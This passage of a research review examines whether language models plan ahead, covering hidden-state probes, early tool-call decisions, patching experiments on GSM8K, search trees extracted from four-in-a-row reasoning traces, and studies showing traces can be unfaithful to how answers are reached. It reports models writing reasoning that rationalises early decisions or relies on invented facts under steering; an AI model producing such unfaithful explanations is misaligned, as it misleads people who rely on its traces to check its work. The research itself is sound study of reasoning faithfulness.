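A long horizon can be misleading too. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) describes a test in which language models write sequences of numbers. A regression predicts later numbers from one hidden state, up to 172 tokens (about 58 numbers) ahead, and the share of variance it explains (R²) is used to measure the strength of planning. But suppose some prompts require numbers around 20 and others require numbers around 80. A hidden state that stored only the average for its prompt would predict the 58th number about as well as the second, so R² would barely change with distance. The horizon would look very long even though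 the model had not planned any of the individual numbers.

### Prepared for later, or left there by accident

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, asked how much one hidden state of GPT-J-6B, a language model with six billion parameters, contains about the tokens after the next one. In their example, the text is "Madison Square Garden is located in" and the model continues with "New York City". They tried to recover "York" from the hidden state at "in" by four methods:

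- a linear map from the hidden state to scores for the later token,
- a linear map to the later token's final hidden state, which the model's own last step then decodes,
- copying the hidden state into an unrelated prompt, such as a request to "tell me more about" something, and letting the model continue,
- copying it into a prompt of ten trained vectors, optimised to bring out the later tokens.

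The trained prompt worked best. At the best layers, it matched the model's own later predictions more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a bigram baseline based on how often one token follows another. It was right 95% of the time when the model was at least 90% confident, and 26% of the time when the model's confidence was below 30%.

The test somewhat favoured the method. Pal and colleagues used only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which skewed the sample toward predictable text. In the two copying methods, they also added the intervening tokens to the prompt, so the prompt already contained "New" when the model had to produce "York". A language model given "New" can do better than a bigram table even without the copied state. A better baseline would have used the same trained prompt with a hidden state from an unrelated text.

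Even with a perfect baseline, the hidden state might contain "York" only because "York" is closely tied to "New". Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for why a hidden state contains information about later tokens. Under "pre-caching", the model computes something at the current position because it will be useful later, even if it is useless now. Under "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to help later too.

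Their test changes the training. Let ℓⱼ be the prediction error at position j. Ordinary training adjusts the computation at position i to reduce ℓᵢ, but also to reduce every later error that depends on it:

change at position i ∝ −(∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + ∂ℓᵢ₊₁/∂θᵢ + ∂ℓᵢ₊₂/∂θᵢ + …),

where θᵢ stands for the network's weights as used at position i. "Myopic" training keeps the first term and deletes the rest. Later positions can still read the earlier hidden states, but nothing in training rewards the earlier positions for preparing them. If the myopic model does about as well as the ordinary one, breadcrumbs are enough. Wu and colleagues call the difference in error the myopia gap.

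They first built a task in which it helps to compute values before they are needed. At each position n, a small two-layer network receives a random number xₙ and a switch that is on with probability p. If the switch is off, the network should output xₙ. If it is on, the network should output the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers. The value sin(10xₙ) is never needed at position n, but if the network computes it there anyway, it only has to add up ten stored values later. Otherwise, it must compute ten sines at once in a single layer.

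The ordinarily trained networks learned to compute values in advance. Linear probes found sin(10xₙ) after the first layer, although it has practically no linear relation to the input. With p = 0.01, the normalised error was 0.096 after ordinary training and 1.10 after myopic training, compared with 1.26 for a network that always outputs zero. At that setting, about 90% of the sine values are never needed (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), but the ordinarily trained network still learned to compute them.

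Wu and colleagues found much less pre-caching on natural language in small models such as GPT-2, which suggests breadcrumbs. The gap grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. Even that is very small by 2026 standards, so the trend matters more than the result for small models. Pre-caching also isn't quite planning as defined here, because the network can store the sine for a later step without representing that step.

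### Reading ahead along a chain of thought

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, measured the horizon throughout the written reasoning. Their probe, Tele-Lens, passes a hidden state h through a narrow trained layer and then through the model's own unembedding matrix W_U:

h̃ = B · GeLU(A(h + e_k))

p = softmax(W_U h̃)

A compresses the hidden state to 256 numbers, GeLU (a smooth relative of ReLU) is applied to them, and B expands the result. The vector e_k specifies how many tokens ahead to predict. Without e_k, the same design predicts the final answer, and with a different last step it predicts the length of the reasoning. Since the probe isn't linear, it could do some of the inference itself, so its successes are weaker evidence about what the hidden state contains than its failures.

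Xu and colleagues used 12 tasks of three types. The explicitly compositional tasks require a chain of small operations. In Parity, the model determines whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. In Cycle, it determines whether two points lie on the same loop of a graph, and in Subsum, it finds the last digit of a maximum sum. The second type consists of mathematics and logic problems in ordinary language, and the third consists of questions that depend mainly on knowledge or on understanding a text. Every answer is a single token, often an option letter. The researchers tested Qwen3-32B and a 7B model that they trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning, as an "upper bound" on internal planning. That label is generous, because the training encouraged the model to reason in writing and did not specifically reward working out the answer beforehand.

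On Parity, the probe was at chance until the model had counted the last digit. In the specialised model, the right answer had a probability of 0.51 after the second-last digit and 0.97 after the last. In Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.51 to 0.94. On Cycle, the answer became readable only after the model had written out a complete path or loop.

The late jump is expected, because counting one digit at a time gives the parity only near the end. The long flat stretch before it is more informative, because all the digits are in the prompt and a network that could count them in one pass would have the answer before it wrote anything. The models were also close to chance when they had to answer without a chain of thought. So the models used the written steps to compute something they had not already computed in their hidden states.

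The models may still have had a plan. A person can plan to go through the digits in order, keep a running count and report whether it is even, all without knowing the answer. A probe for the answer can't detect such a plan. A probe that predicts upcoming tokens comes closer to doing so. In the specialised model, the right token was among this probe's top five guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy then fell with distance. Accuracy held up further ahead on Parity and Cycle, where the written solutions follow a regular pattern. The model may represent the coming steps of its procedure on these tasks, or the probe may have learned the pattern. Training a probe on only the last few written tokens would help to tell which.

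On knowledge questions, a probe could often partly recover the answer from the hidden states at the first few tokens of the reasoning. Xu and colleagues found that, on almost all tasks, the probe was less accurate than the model answering directly, and much less accurate than the model reasoning in writing. If the early hidden states had contained the result of a worked-out solution, the probe's accuracy should have been closer to that of written reasoning. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a probe can miss information, but it fits their view that the early signal is a rough impression.

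The impression is still useful for deciding when a model can skip its reasoning. When the researchers let Qwen3-32B do this if the early reading was confident enough, it skipped its reasoning on 16.2% of the questions in one common-sense set and on none of the Parity problems. Average accuracy over all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

The length of the reasoning was mostly hard to predict from its beginning. Parity and Subsum seemed to be exceptions, but on both tasks the reasoning grows with the length of the input, which the model has already read. Prediction was poor on Cycle, where the length of the reasoning depends on the distance between the two points. This matters for studies that treat length as evidence of planning. *LARFT* (2026), a study of length instructions, probes the hidden state at the first generated token and interprets a high correlation with the final length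 as a strategy formed in advance. Some of that correlation may come from a length stated in the prompt.

### Measuring shared information instead of probe accuracy

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues object to probes on more general grounds. A probe's score depends on its capacity and on how complex its target is, so scores for different targets aren't directly comparable. They instead train an auxiliary network to compress all the hidden states of the prompt below the final layer into one of a limited number of codes, a. Another network does the same for the final-layer state that determines a later token, giving a code b. They then count how often each pair of codes occurs together and compute

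I = Σ p(a, b) · log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

If the codes are independent, p(a, b) equals p(a)p(b), so every logarithm is zero and I is zero. If a particular prompt code usually comes with a particular code for the fifth token, I is positive at a distance of five.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divide each curve by its highest value, so only its shape is meaningful. The steep fall for artificial grammar and the rise towards the second intermediate node in path-finding therefore show how each model distributes its information over distance, but not which model stores more. The rise may also reflect the task, since the second node leads directly to the goal and the researchers think it is less uncertain.

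For the comparison of unused correct paths with decoys, each graph contained two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common, and the researchers looked only at problems the model had solved. For both path lengths, the more accurate of the two models they trained also held more information about the unused correct path, relative to the decoy:

| Path length and training | Accuracy | Information on unused correct path, relative to decoy |
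|---|---|---|
| 4 nodes, one token at a time | 92% | 7.60 |
| 4 nodes, several tokens at a time | 88% | 6.29 |
| 6 nodes, one token at a time | 60% | 1.45 |
| 6 nodes, several tokens at a time | 85% | 1.82 |

This result only hints that better solvers track more than one route, since it comes from two pairs of models. A network could also produce it by marking every node between start and goal and then following the stronger branch, without comparing complete routes.

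### Decisions before the reasoning starts

The studies so far suggest that hidden states reach only a short way ahead on anything that needs several steps. Two other studies from 2026 found that models commit early, and both cover the choice of tools a model can call, such as a weather service or a search engine.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained linear probes to predict whether a reasoning model would call a tool at all. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Just before the first reasoning token, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 for all four pairings of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 for three. (AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random "tool" case above a random "no tool" case, so 0.5 is chance.) The probes predicted less well about 5% of the way through the reasoning, but were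 close to perfect again at the end. Their early and final predictions agreed in more than 80% of cases.

Much of this could come from the prompt. Some When2Call examples offer no tools, so the decision is trivial. In BFCL, the cases that need a tool come from one subset and those that don't come from another, so any difference in style between the subsets would help the probe. A classifier trained on the prompt text would show how much of the 0.95 the prompt doesn't explain.

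To test whether the models use the signal, the researchers averaged the hidden states from just before reasoning, separately for "tool" and "no tool" cases, and steered the models with the difference between the two averages. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions. In one case, a user asked to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Two judging models agreed on how to classify 58 of the reversals in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call. In 53 of those 58, the reasoning relied on invented facts, values or intentions.

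The vector's direction matters, because vectors from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions. But Esakkiraja and colleagues added their vector both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. The vector was still affecting the model when it made its decision, so the result can't show that the state before the reasoning determined the choice. Steering reversed more decisions when Qwen3-4B reasoned than when it answered at once (62% against 29% in one comparison), but this may be only because more tokens were steered. A better test would repeat the experiment with the vector added only at the last token of the prompt.

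Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, used a method that needs no probe. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, added the marker that ends it and the beginning of an answer, and let the model complete the answer. This gives a sequence A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, in which A₀ is the answer without any reasoning. The answer settles at the last change in this sequence. The table shows how often it never changed, in percent:

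| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool from a list | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.3 |
| Multiple choice | 58.6 | 67.9 | 56.1 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5 | 60.1 | 74.7 |
| Numeric answer in mathematics | 19.4 | 31.2 | 9.9 |

The headline result, that Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries, therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks. For numeric answers, the claim in the title is only half right. The answer usually did change, but Qwen3-4B wrote 43% of its reasoning after the last change. On three harder benchmarks, the share ranged from 32% to 67%. (The corresponding figures for tool choice must leave out the examples without any change, since there all of the reasoning comes after the decision.)

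Reasoning after the answer last changes can still be useful. A check may be worth doing even if it finds no mistake, because its result isn't known in advance. But using a probe to decide when to stop saved about 500 tokens per query on Qwen3-4B with an accuracy loss of under 2%, so at least some of the text was unnecessary.

A forced answer is what the model produces when it has to answer at once, so the model may also not have represented it before the interruption. Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B briefly changed its answer and then returned to the earlier one an average of 2.0 times per chain on multiple-choice questions and 3.4 times on numeric ones. These short-lived answers may be little more than guesses.

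### Right answers from failed reasoning

If answers can be available early, a model might also have the right answer in its hidden states while its written reasoning goes wrong. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested this on the 1,319 arithmetic word problems in the GSM8K test set. They ran each problem twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once with an instruction to give only the number. They then copied the hidden state of one reasoning token from the first run into the last position of the second prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

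Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with reasoning and 8.7% without. With patching, it solved 99.5%, including all but six of the 211 problems it had failed with reasoning. This result resembles the chess puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favored the right move but its output did not. However, the chess result came from reading an unaltered run, while patching starts a new run.

The 99.5% figure counts a problem as solved if any one patch works, among patches tried at every reasoning token and about half of the layers. A user who didn't know the answer couldn't tell which of these many patches had worked. In the median failed problem, 8.1% of the patches led to the right answer.

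What the model wrote after a patch matters even more. It was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out full reasoning despite the instruction, but only 10.8% of the time when it went straight to a number, hardly better than without patching. One problem asks when bamboo that is already 20 feet tall and grows 30 inches a day will reach 600 inches. The original reasoning divided 600 by 30 and left out the present height. After the researchers copied in the hidden state of the word "find", the model converted 20 feet to 240 inches, subtracted, divided 360 by 30 and got 12 days. Since it calculated this in the new text, the copied state need not have contained 12.

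The other patterns support the same conclusion. Patches from the first quarter of the reasoning succeeded more often than patches from the last quarter (33.6% against 22.0%), and patches from verbs worked better than patches from the results of calculations. One would expect the opposite if the hidden states carried finished solutions. A patch from an early verb seems to be good at making the model start reasoning, which gives it a second chance at the problem.

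As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems and replaced the copied states with random vectors of the same length. The right answer still appeared in 20.7% of cases, so the content of the copied state matters. But with about 650 patches per problem, even random vectors might solve most problems at least once, so the 99.5% should be compared with the share of problems that random vectors solve at least once. It would also be useful to let the model reason afresh as many times as there were patches and count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. Another useful comparison would be to copy in the hidden state of an early verb from a different problem. If the state for "find" in a question about pears also leads to the right answer about bamboo, it prompted the model to reason but didn't contain the solution.

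### From an early answer to a plan

An early answer can come from surface cues. A request that mentions the weather, next to a tool called "get weather", suggests a tool call before the model has processed any details. One can test for this by changing a detail so that the right decision reverses but the cues remain, for example by limiting the tool to European cities when the user asks about Mexico. If the early reading still indicates a tool call, it reflects a guess from the cues, whereas a changed reading shows that the model has at least used the relevant detail. Parity has this control built in, because changing one digit reverses the answer and leaves almost everything else the same.

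Passing that test shows that the model computed the answer early, but not that it represented any steps. The model may have recalled the answer as a fact, or found it in one pass by a method unrelated to the text it goes on to write. In the bamboo problem, a probe that finds 12 before the reasoning begins has found only an outcome. Evidence of a plan would also include representations of 240 and 360, and some sign that the model will use them in that order. The next step would be to replace the early representation of 240 with one of 120. A model that follows the plan should then subtract 120 in writing and arrive at 16 days, even though the prompt still says 20 feet.

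The answer could also act as a goal. Suppose a researcher replaces 12 with 20 in the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and changes nothing else. If the model then writes plausible steps that lead to 20, the early answer shaped the reasoning. It would then meet the definition of a plan, and the steps would be the kind of rationalisation that Maar and colleagues describe. If the model writes the correct steps and arrives at 12, the early answer was a guess that the reasoning didn't depend on.

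### Why the studies disagree

Most of the disagreement disappears when one sorts the results by task.

| Task | What can be read early | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to call a tool, or which one | The choice, usually before any reasoning | The request and the list of tools often settle it in one pass |
| Knowledge questions with options | Often a rough version of the answer | Recall takes few steps, and the options limit the guesses |
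| Mathematics with a numeric answer | An answer that usually changes later | The result depends on intermediate values |
| Parity, Cycle | Nothing better than chance until the end | A single digit or connection can reverse the answer |
| Short paths through a graph | Information about later nodes and unused routes | The model must write the path without any working |
| Artificial grammar | Mainly the next few tokens | Most constraints are local |

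How early a probe can find the answer seems to depend on whether the network can compute it within its fixed number of layers. If it can, the answer may be there before the first written word, and the reasoning can then only confirm or overturn it. Otherwise, the model has to write intermediate results and read them back, and a probe can't find the answer until the model has computed it.

The studies also differ in whether they predict tool calls or individual tokens. A hidden state may indicate with near certainty that the model will call the weather tool, yet contain no representation of the eighth token from now. From that same state, a tool study would correctly report early commitment, and a token probe would correctly report a short horizon.

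The two graph tasks are the hardest to reconcile, because probe accuracy for the answer stayed at chance on Cycle, while in path-finding the prompt's hidden states already contained information about later nodes. Training may explain part of this difference. The path-finding models learned to output the path directly, so they had to work it out in their hidden states. The models that Xu and colleagues tested on Cycle could write down one connection after another and had little to gain from computing the answer early. To check this, one could train a model to answer small Cycle problems without any written steps, then let it reason in writing and probe it again. If the answer now appears at the start, its late appearance in the original models was at least partly due to how they had learned to solve the task, rather than a limit on what their layers can compute.

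## Checking whether a model acts on the search it writes down

A reasoning model that plays a board game often writes something like "if I go here, they block there, and then I can win on the other side". Each line of play ends in a position that a formula can score, so a researcher can work out which move the written search favours and check whether the model plays it.

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on a grid of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. Unlike in Connect Four, a piece can go on any empty square. The researchers chose this game partly because language models' training data probably contains much less about it than about chess, so the models should rely less on memory when they play.

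### Turning a trace into a tree

Chen and colleagues had 27 models play each other, four games per pair. The developers of 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, provide only summaries of the reasoning, so the analysis covers the other 14. Those models produced 9,696 full reasoning traces in 1,092 games.

GPT-5 then acted as a judge, reading each trace and listing the moves the model had explicitly considered. For example, the judge might produce the list [[(2,4), [(1,3)], [(2,2)]], [(0,3)]], in which each pair gives a row and a column, counted from zero. In this trace, the model considered two first moves, (2,4) and (0,3), with two possible replies to (2,4) and none to (0,3). The depth of such a tree is the number of moves in its longest line, counting both players' moves, and its breadth is the number of first moves. Both are 2 here.

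To check the judge, an annotator built trees by hand for 140 traces, ten from each model. The judge's trees scored 0.956 for similarity to the annotator's, on a scale from 0 to 1. They matched exactly in 75% of cases and had the same maximum depth in 98.6%. The judge found 97% of the annotator's moves at depth 1 but only 84% at depth 4. It added about as many wrong moves as it missed correct ones, so it didn't systematically make the trees too shallow.

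### Two rules that disagree about one tree

A tree doesn't determine the best move until its positions have values. Chen and colleagues use a heuristic value, which is a quick estimate of how good a position s is for the model:

h(s) = w₀(c_self − c_opp) + Σ wᵢ(C_self · nᵢ,self − C_opp · nᵢ,opp)

Here c is larger when a player's pieces are closer to the centre, and the nᵢ count four patterns (two adjacent pieces, two pieces with a gap, three in a row and four in a row) that the opponent hasn't blocked. The formula multiplies the pattern terms by C for the player who moves next and by 1 for the other player. The researchers fit C and the weights w to each model's moves. They adapted the formula from *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023), which used it to model human players.

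Minimax backup carries these values from the ends of the lines back to the first moves. If the opponent moves next, a position takes the lowest value among the positions that follow it, because the opponent will choose whatever is worst for the model. If the model moves next, the position takes the highest value. The full-tree rule applies this to the whole tree, while the myopic rule scores only the positions right after the first moves.

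Suppose a model considers two first moves in its trace. Move A gives it three in a row, but the opponent can block with a piece that also creates a threat (reply a₁). Move B poses less of an immediate threat.

| Moves written in the trace | Heuristic value of the position reached |
|---|---|
| A | 3 |
| A, then a₁ | −4 |
| A, then a₂ | 2 |
| B | 1 |
| B, then b₁ | 2 |
| B, then b₂ | 1 |
| B, then b₂, then x | −2 |
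| B, then b₂, then y | 1 |

Under the full-tree rule, A is worth min(−4, 2) = −4. After b₂ the model can choose between x and y, so b₂ is worth max(−2, 1) = 1. B is therefore worth min(2, 1) = 1, and this rule chooses B. The myopic rule compares 3 with 1 and chooses A.

Chen and colleagues turn values into predictions by applying softmax to the values of the first moves. This gives A a probability of 88% under the myopic rule and 0.7% under the full-tree rule. If the model plays A, the penalty is −ln 0.88 ≈ 0.13 for the myopic rule and about 5.0 for the full-tree rule. The rule with the lower average penalty over all of a model's moves fits that model better.

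A third rule mixes the two. Each position's value is (1 − γ) times its own heuristic value plus γ times the value backed up from the positions that follow it. This is the myopic rule when γ = 0 and the full-tree rule when γ = 1. In the example, A is worth 3 − 7γ and B is worth 1 for any γ, so the choice switches from A to B once γ exceeds 2/7 (about 0.29).

### Shallow trees, and a difficult comparison with people

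The models that wrote larger trees tended to win more games. The trees' maximum depth averaged 1.78 moves, and the averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48, so a typical trace lists several first moves and follows few of them further. In the 140 hand-annotated traces, about 70% of the moves were at depth 1.

Breadth and depth were correlated across models. In a regression that included both, breadth predicted the win rate (coefficient 0.075, p = 0.0025) and depth did not (−0.015, p = 0.82). With at most 14 models, the regression can't rule out a moderate effect of depth. Models that consider more first moves may also be stronger in other ways.

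Chen and colleagues contrast the 1.78 with a depth of 4 to 6 for people playing the same game. But the human figure comes from van Opheusden and colleagues, who fitted a search model to people's moves and did not ask them what they had considered. They define planning depth as the length of the line that the fitted model rates best for both sides. They note that people probably plan the later moves in this line only loosely, and that the fitted model often keeps searching after its decision has stopped changing. Adding a rule for stopping early lowered the estimated depths, and the players' own accounts also suggested lower depths. Those accounts are the closest human equivalent of a chain of thought, so people who think aloud would be a better comparison group.

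How deeply people search also depends on their experience with the game. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) treats a search about five moves deep as a model of expert play, based on people who had played for hours. People search much less deeply in a game that is new to them, as the paper's title suggests, and four-in-a-row is probably fairly new to a language model.

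Chen and colleagues also say that human expertise in this game rests primarily on deeper search, a stronger claim than the human data support. Van Opheusden and colleagues trained players over five sessions, and the players gained about 90 Elo points, a measure of playing strength. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights.

### The myopic rule fits better

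For all 13 models with enough usable data, the myopic rule fitted the moves better than the full-tree rule. The myopic rule alone predicted the move on 1,236 turns, and the full-tree rule alone did so on 512. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. In the human data, tree search predicted moves better than a myopic rule. The models' trees still contained useful information, because a rule that ignored them and scored every legal move did worse than the myopic rule.

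To test whether their fitting method could tell the rules apart, the researchers generated artificial moves from each rule, using the models' real trees, and checked which rule fitted those moves better. This worked for 12 of the 13 models. The exception was Kimi-K2-Instruct, which had the fewest turns.

These results depend on the assumed heuristic, so Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more general one that counts every mix of the two players' pieces in each line of four squares. The myopic rule again fitted every model better. γ was zero for ten models, but it was 0.21 and 0.23 for two others and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. They describe these values as small, but a γ of 0.44 would change the choice from A to B in the example above, so at least one model may use some of its deeper search.

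The "myopic" rule is also less short-sighted than its name suggests. If a move leaves the opponent with three in a row and an open end, the heuristic counts this against the model, so the rule can avoid an immediate loss even if the model hasn't written out the opponent's reply. The multiplier C determines how much such threats matter. It was the only fitted parameter that predicted a model's win rate, and models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more often. Models may therefore do some look-ahead when they evaluate a position, as the chess network did when it used a later move without writing anything.

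The trees may also put the full-tree rule at a disadvantage. When a trace lists rows 0, 1 and 3 as the moves an opponent needs for a vertical line, the judge's instructions require three alternative replies. The trace describes one threat made of three moves, but the rule scores three positions that each contain only one of them. The rule also compares lines of different lengths, and a position usually looks worse just after the opponent has added a piece. If a model writes out replies mainly for the moves it favours, the full-tree rule will tend to give those moves lower scores. The test with artificial moves can't detect either problem, because one of the two rules produced the moves in that test.

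### Cutting branches out of the trace

The fitted rules show which moves are associated with which trees, but not whether the text influenced the choice. To test this, Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 label each paragraph of three models' traces by its role and by the moves it considered. They then deleted some paragraphs, gave each model the edited trace as its own reasoning, ended the reasoning there and had the model state a move.

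They always deleted the paragraphs that announce the final decision, since the model could otherwise just repeat it. They then deleted the whole branch about the chosen move and restored parts of it. As a control, they did the same with the largest branch about a move the model had not chosen. The table shows how often the move changed, in percent, for the three models in order:

| Deleted from the trace | Branch of the chosen move | Largest other branch |
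|---|---|---|
| Final decision and whole branch | 32.0, 38.8, 60.2 | 1.2, 0.0, 0.4 |
| The same, but with paragraphs about first moves alone restored | 4.1, 2.5, 4.5 | 2.1, 0.0, 1.7 |
| The same, but with paragraphs about replies alone also restored | 3.7, 2.1, 2.4 | 1.7, 0.0, 1.7 |

Deleting the final decision alone changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns.

The first row is good evidence that the trace matters. Removing the branch about the chosen move often led the models to choose a different one, while removing another branch made almost no difference. The models still chose the same move without its branch in 40% to 68% of turns, presumably because they could find it again from the board or from the general remarks at the start of the trace.

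The second row supports the claim that the models don't use their deeper search when they choose. The chosen move hardly ever changed, even though every paragraph that considered a reply to it was still missing. But the paragraphs about first moves can include conclusions that may have come from the deeper search. If a model works through three replies to (2,4) and then writes "so (2,4) looks strong", the researchers would restore that conclusion because it mentions only a first move. The result therefore shows that the models don't need to reread their deeper search at the end, but the search may still have affected the conclusions they wrote along the way.

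To test whether a model uses its deeper search, a researcher could stop the trace just after the replies to (2,4), before the model has drawn its conclusion. They could then replace a harmless reply with one that wins for the opponent and let the model continue. A model that uses its search should reject (2,4). The winning reply must be legal and winning on the actual board, because otherwise the model might dismiss the edited line as a mistake.

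Chen and colleagues also point out that their results come from a single game. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the 13 without full traces include some of the strongest. Newer models, or models playing a game they know well, may make more use of what they write.

### Traces that belong to another problem

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that people shouldn't read the text a model produces before its answer as reasoning at all. They agree that producing these "intermediate tokens" improves the answers, and that some passages may happen to make sense to a reader. They object to relying on whether the text makes sense when deciding whether to trust an answer. They exclude tool calls, which must have a meaning outside the model.

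In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained small language models from scratch to find paths through 30×30 mazes. The training traces record the steps of A*, a search algorithm that repeatedly expands the square with the lowest sum of distance already travelled and estimated distance to the goal. A program can replay such a trace and reject it if a step is illegal or if the trace leads to a different path from the one in the answer.

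One model trained on correct traces solved 79.9% of new mazes of the type it had trained on, and 97.7% of those solutions came with a valid trace. Correct solutions to harder mazes had valid traces less often. In a length experiment with a smaller training set, only 51.8% of the correct solutions to the longest problems had one. This test is strict, because a single illegal step invalidates a trace that may be thousands of tokens long, even though the rest of the trace could still have guided the path.

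Valmeekam and colleagues then trained models on swapped traces, pairing each maze and its correct path with the A* trace of a different maze. The table shows the percentage of mazes solved. "Tree" mazes have no loops, "random-wall" mazes can have loops, and "cave" mazes have open chambers.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | No traces | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Tree | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
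| Tree | Cave | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Random-wall | Random-wall | – | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Random-wall | Cave | – | 62.1 | 95.4 |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given, yet they usually did better, so their traces can't have helped by working through that maze. The extra tokens may have let the network do more hidden computation, or training on long traces may have taught it something general about mazes. When only some of the training traces were swapped, accuracy fell at first and then recovered as the swapped share grew. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistent traces matter more than correct ones. A model can learn to use traces that are always right or to ignore traces that are always irrelevant, but a mixture makes both harder.

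Reinforcement learning, which is also used to train reasoning models, weakened the connection further in some cases. For the model trained on correct traces of random-wall mazes, rewarding correct paths raised accuracy on such mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The traces of the model trained on tree mazes stayed almost entirely valid on that type of maze.

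These experiments show that a trace can improve answers without describing how the model found them, though this may not be true of every trace. To test the models trained on correct traces, one would have to alter a trace partway through and see whether the path changes with it.

The four-in-a-row results support part of the position, since a reader who took the deepest lines in a trace as the reasons for the move would often be wrong. This matters because, in a study that Kambhampati and colleagues cite, people who saw a trace or a summary of it were more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it was right. But a swapped trace is unrelated to its problem, whereas the chosen branch in four-in-a-row was clearly relevant to the choice, since deleting it changed up to 60% of moves.

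Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that intermediate tokens work like learned additions to the prompt that make a correct answer more likely. On this view, the restored paragraphs may have worked only because they named the move again. Restoring only the words "(2,4) is an option" would test this. If those words alone brought the move back, the evaluation in those paragraphs would be unnecessary, like the deeper search.

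### Better play with more written search

Models play better when they search more in writing, which can be taken as evidence that they act on that search. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B at medium and high effort, with the same weights. At high effort it wrote larger trees and won more often. They call this causal evidence that search effort improves play. It does show that more written reasoning helps, but the higher setting may also lead the model to read the board more carefully or check for threats more often. With the more general heuristic, the fitted γ was lower at high effort (0.21) than at medium effort (0.44), so the stronger play doesn't seem to come from giving more weight to deep lines.

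In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model on text from board games, then fine-tuned it to write out a minimax search. The prompt sets the search's breadth and depth. The model lists the best moves with their values, works out the positions they lead to, and carries the values back to the starting position before choosing a move. On 5,980 positions, it produced a search tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time.

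The model played stronger chess as its search budget increased, up to a breadth of 4 and a depth of 2. In one position, it initially ranked a move to d6 highest. After following its top three moves one step further, it identified a capture on g6 as the only winning move and chose that instead. Unlike the myopic rule, the full-tree rule predicts this kind of change.

Schultz and colleagues' model probably differs from the models in four-in-a-row because it was trained on examples in which the final choice follows from the backed-up values. Ordinary reasoning models are mostly rewarded for the final answer, which they can reach without using every line they write. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest rewarding models for using their deeper search. They also consider that the models may have learned to discount their own predictions several moves ahead as unreliable, in which case ignoring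 the deep lines could be sensible.

Stronger play doesn't prove that the written values determine the move, since the swapped traces also raised accuracy. But Schultz and colleagues' format would make this easy to test. If the model uses the written values, changing the value of one final position in the tree should change the later backed-up values and the chosen move in a way that anyone can calculate beforehand.

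### Search steps that a player can explain

In *Limits to Legibility*, Kulveit (2022) makes an argument about human reasoning that is also relevant to these traces. The argument starts with AlphaGo, a Go program that combines tree search with a neural network. The search is easy to explain as a series of board positions, but the network's judgement of each position draws on a huge number of past games and is hard to put into words. An explanation of AlphaGo's reasoning could therefore cover the search but would leave out the most important part, the network's judgements.

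The four-in-a-row traces similarly show which moves the model considered, but not why it found one position better than another. However, these models seem to make little use of their deeper search when they choose a move, whereas in Kulveit's example, AlphaGo, the search contributes to the choice.

Kulveit also warns that demanding explanations can produce misleading ones. AlphaGo could output, as an explanation, a few lines that happen to agree with the network's judgement. When people keep a conclusion after someone refutes their argument for it, that suggests the argument was never their real reason. The deletion experiment is a rough version of that test. Deleting the deeper lines mostly left the models' moves unchanged, but deleting the whole branch often changed them, so the branch as a whole was more than a justification added afterwards.

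The evaluation may also be partly explainable. Chen and colleagues approximated it with a formula that has only six fitted parameters, and one of them, the weight on the opponent's threats, helped explain which models won. An outsider can therefore describe some of how a model evaluates positions even if the model never writes it down. A comment on *Limits to Legibility* suggests another approach, in which a player who doubts AlphaGo's move would propose an alternative and AlphaGo would play it out.

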